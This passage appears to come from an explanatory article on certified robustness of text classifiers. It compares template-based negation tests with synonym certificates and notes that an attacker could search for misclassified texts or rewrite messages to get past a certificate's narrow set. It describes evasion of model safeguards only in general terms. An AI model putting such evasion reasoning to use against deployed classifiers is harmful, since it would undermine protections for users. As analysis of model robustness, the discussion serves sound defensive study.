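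This test covers changes that a synonym certificate leaves out, but it measures an average over generated examples. The model in the example could pass while misclassifying about one in seven negated texts, and an attacker could search for those texts. A certificate covers every text in its set, which is usually far larger than templates could cover.

The proof is still valid when the set is narrow, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is a stand-in for attacks that preserve meaning. The proof's value depends on the attacker. Software that only swaps words from a known list can't get past a valid certificate for that list, but a person who rewrites the whole message can. Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend certification mainly for safety-critical and security-critical uses because it takes so much computation. But in security, attackers have the strongest reason to try changes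 that the list leaves out.
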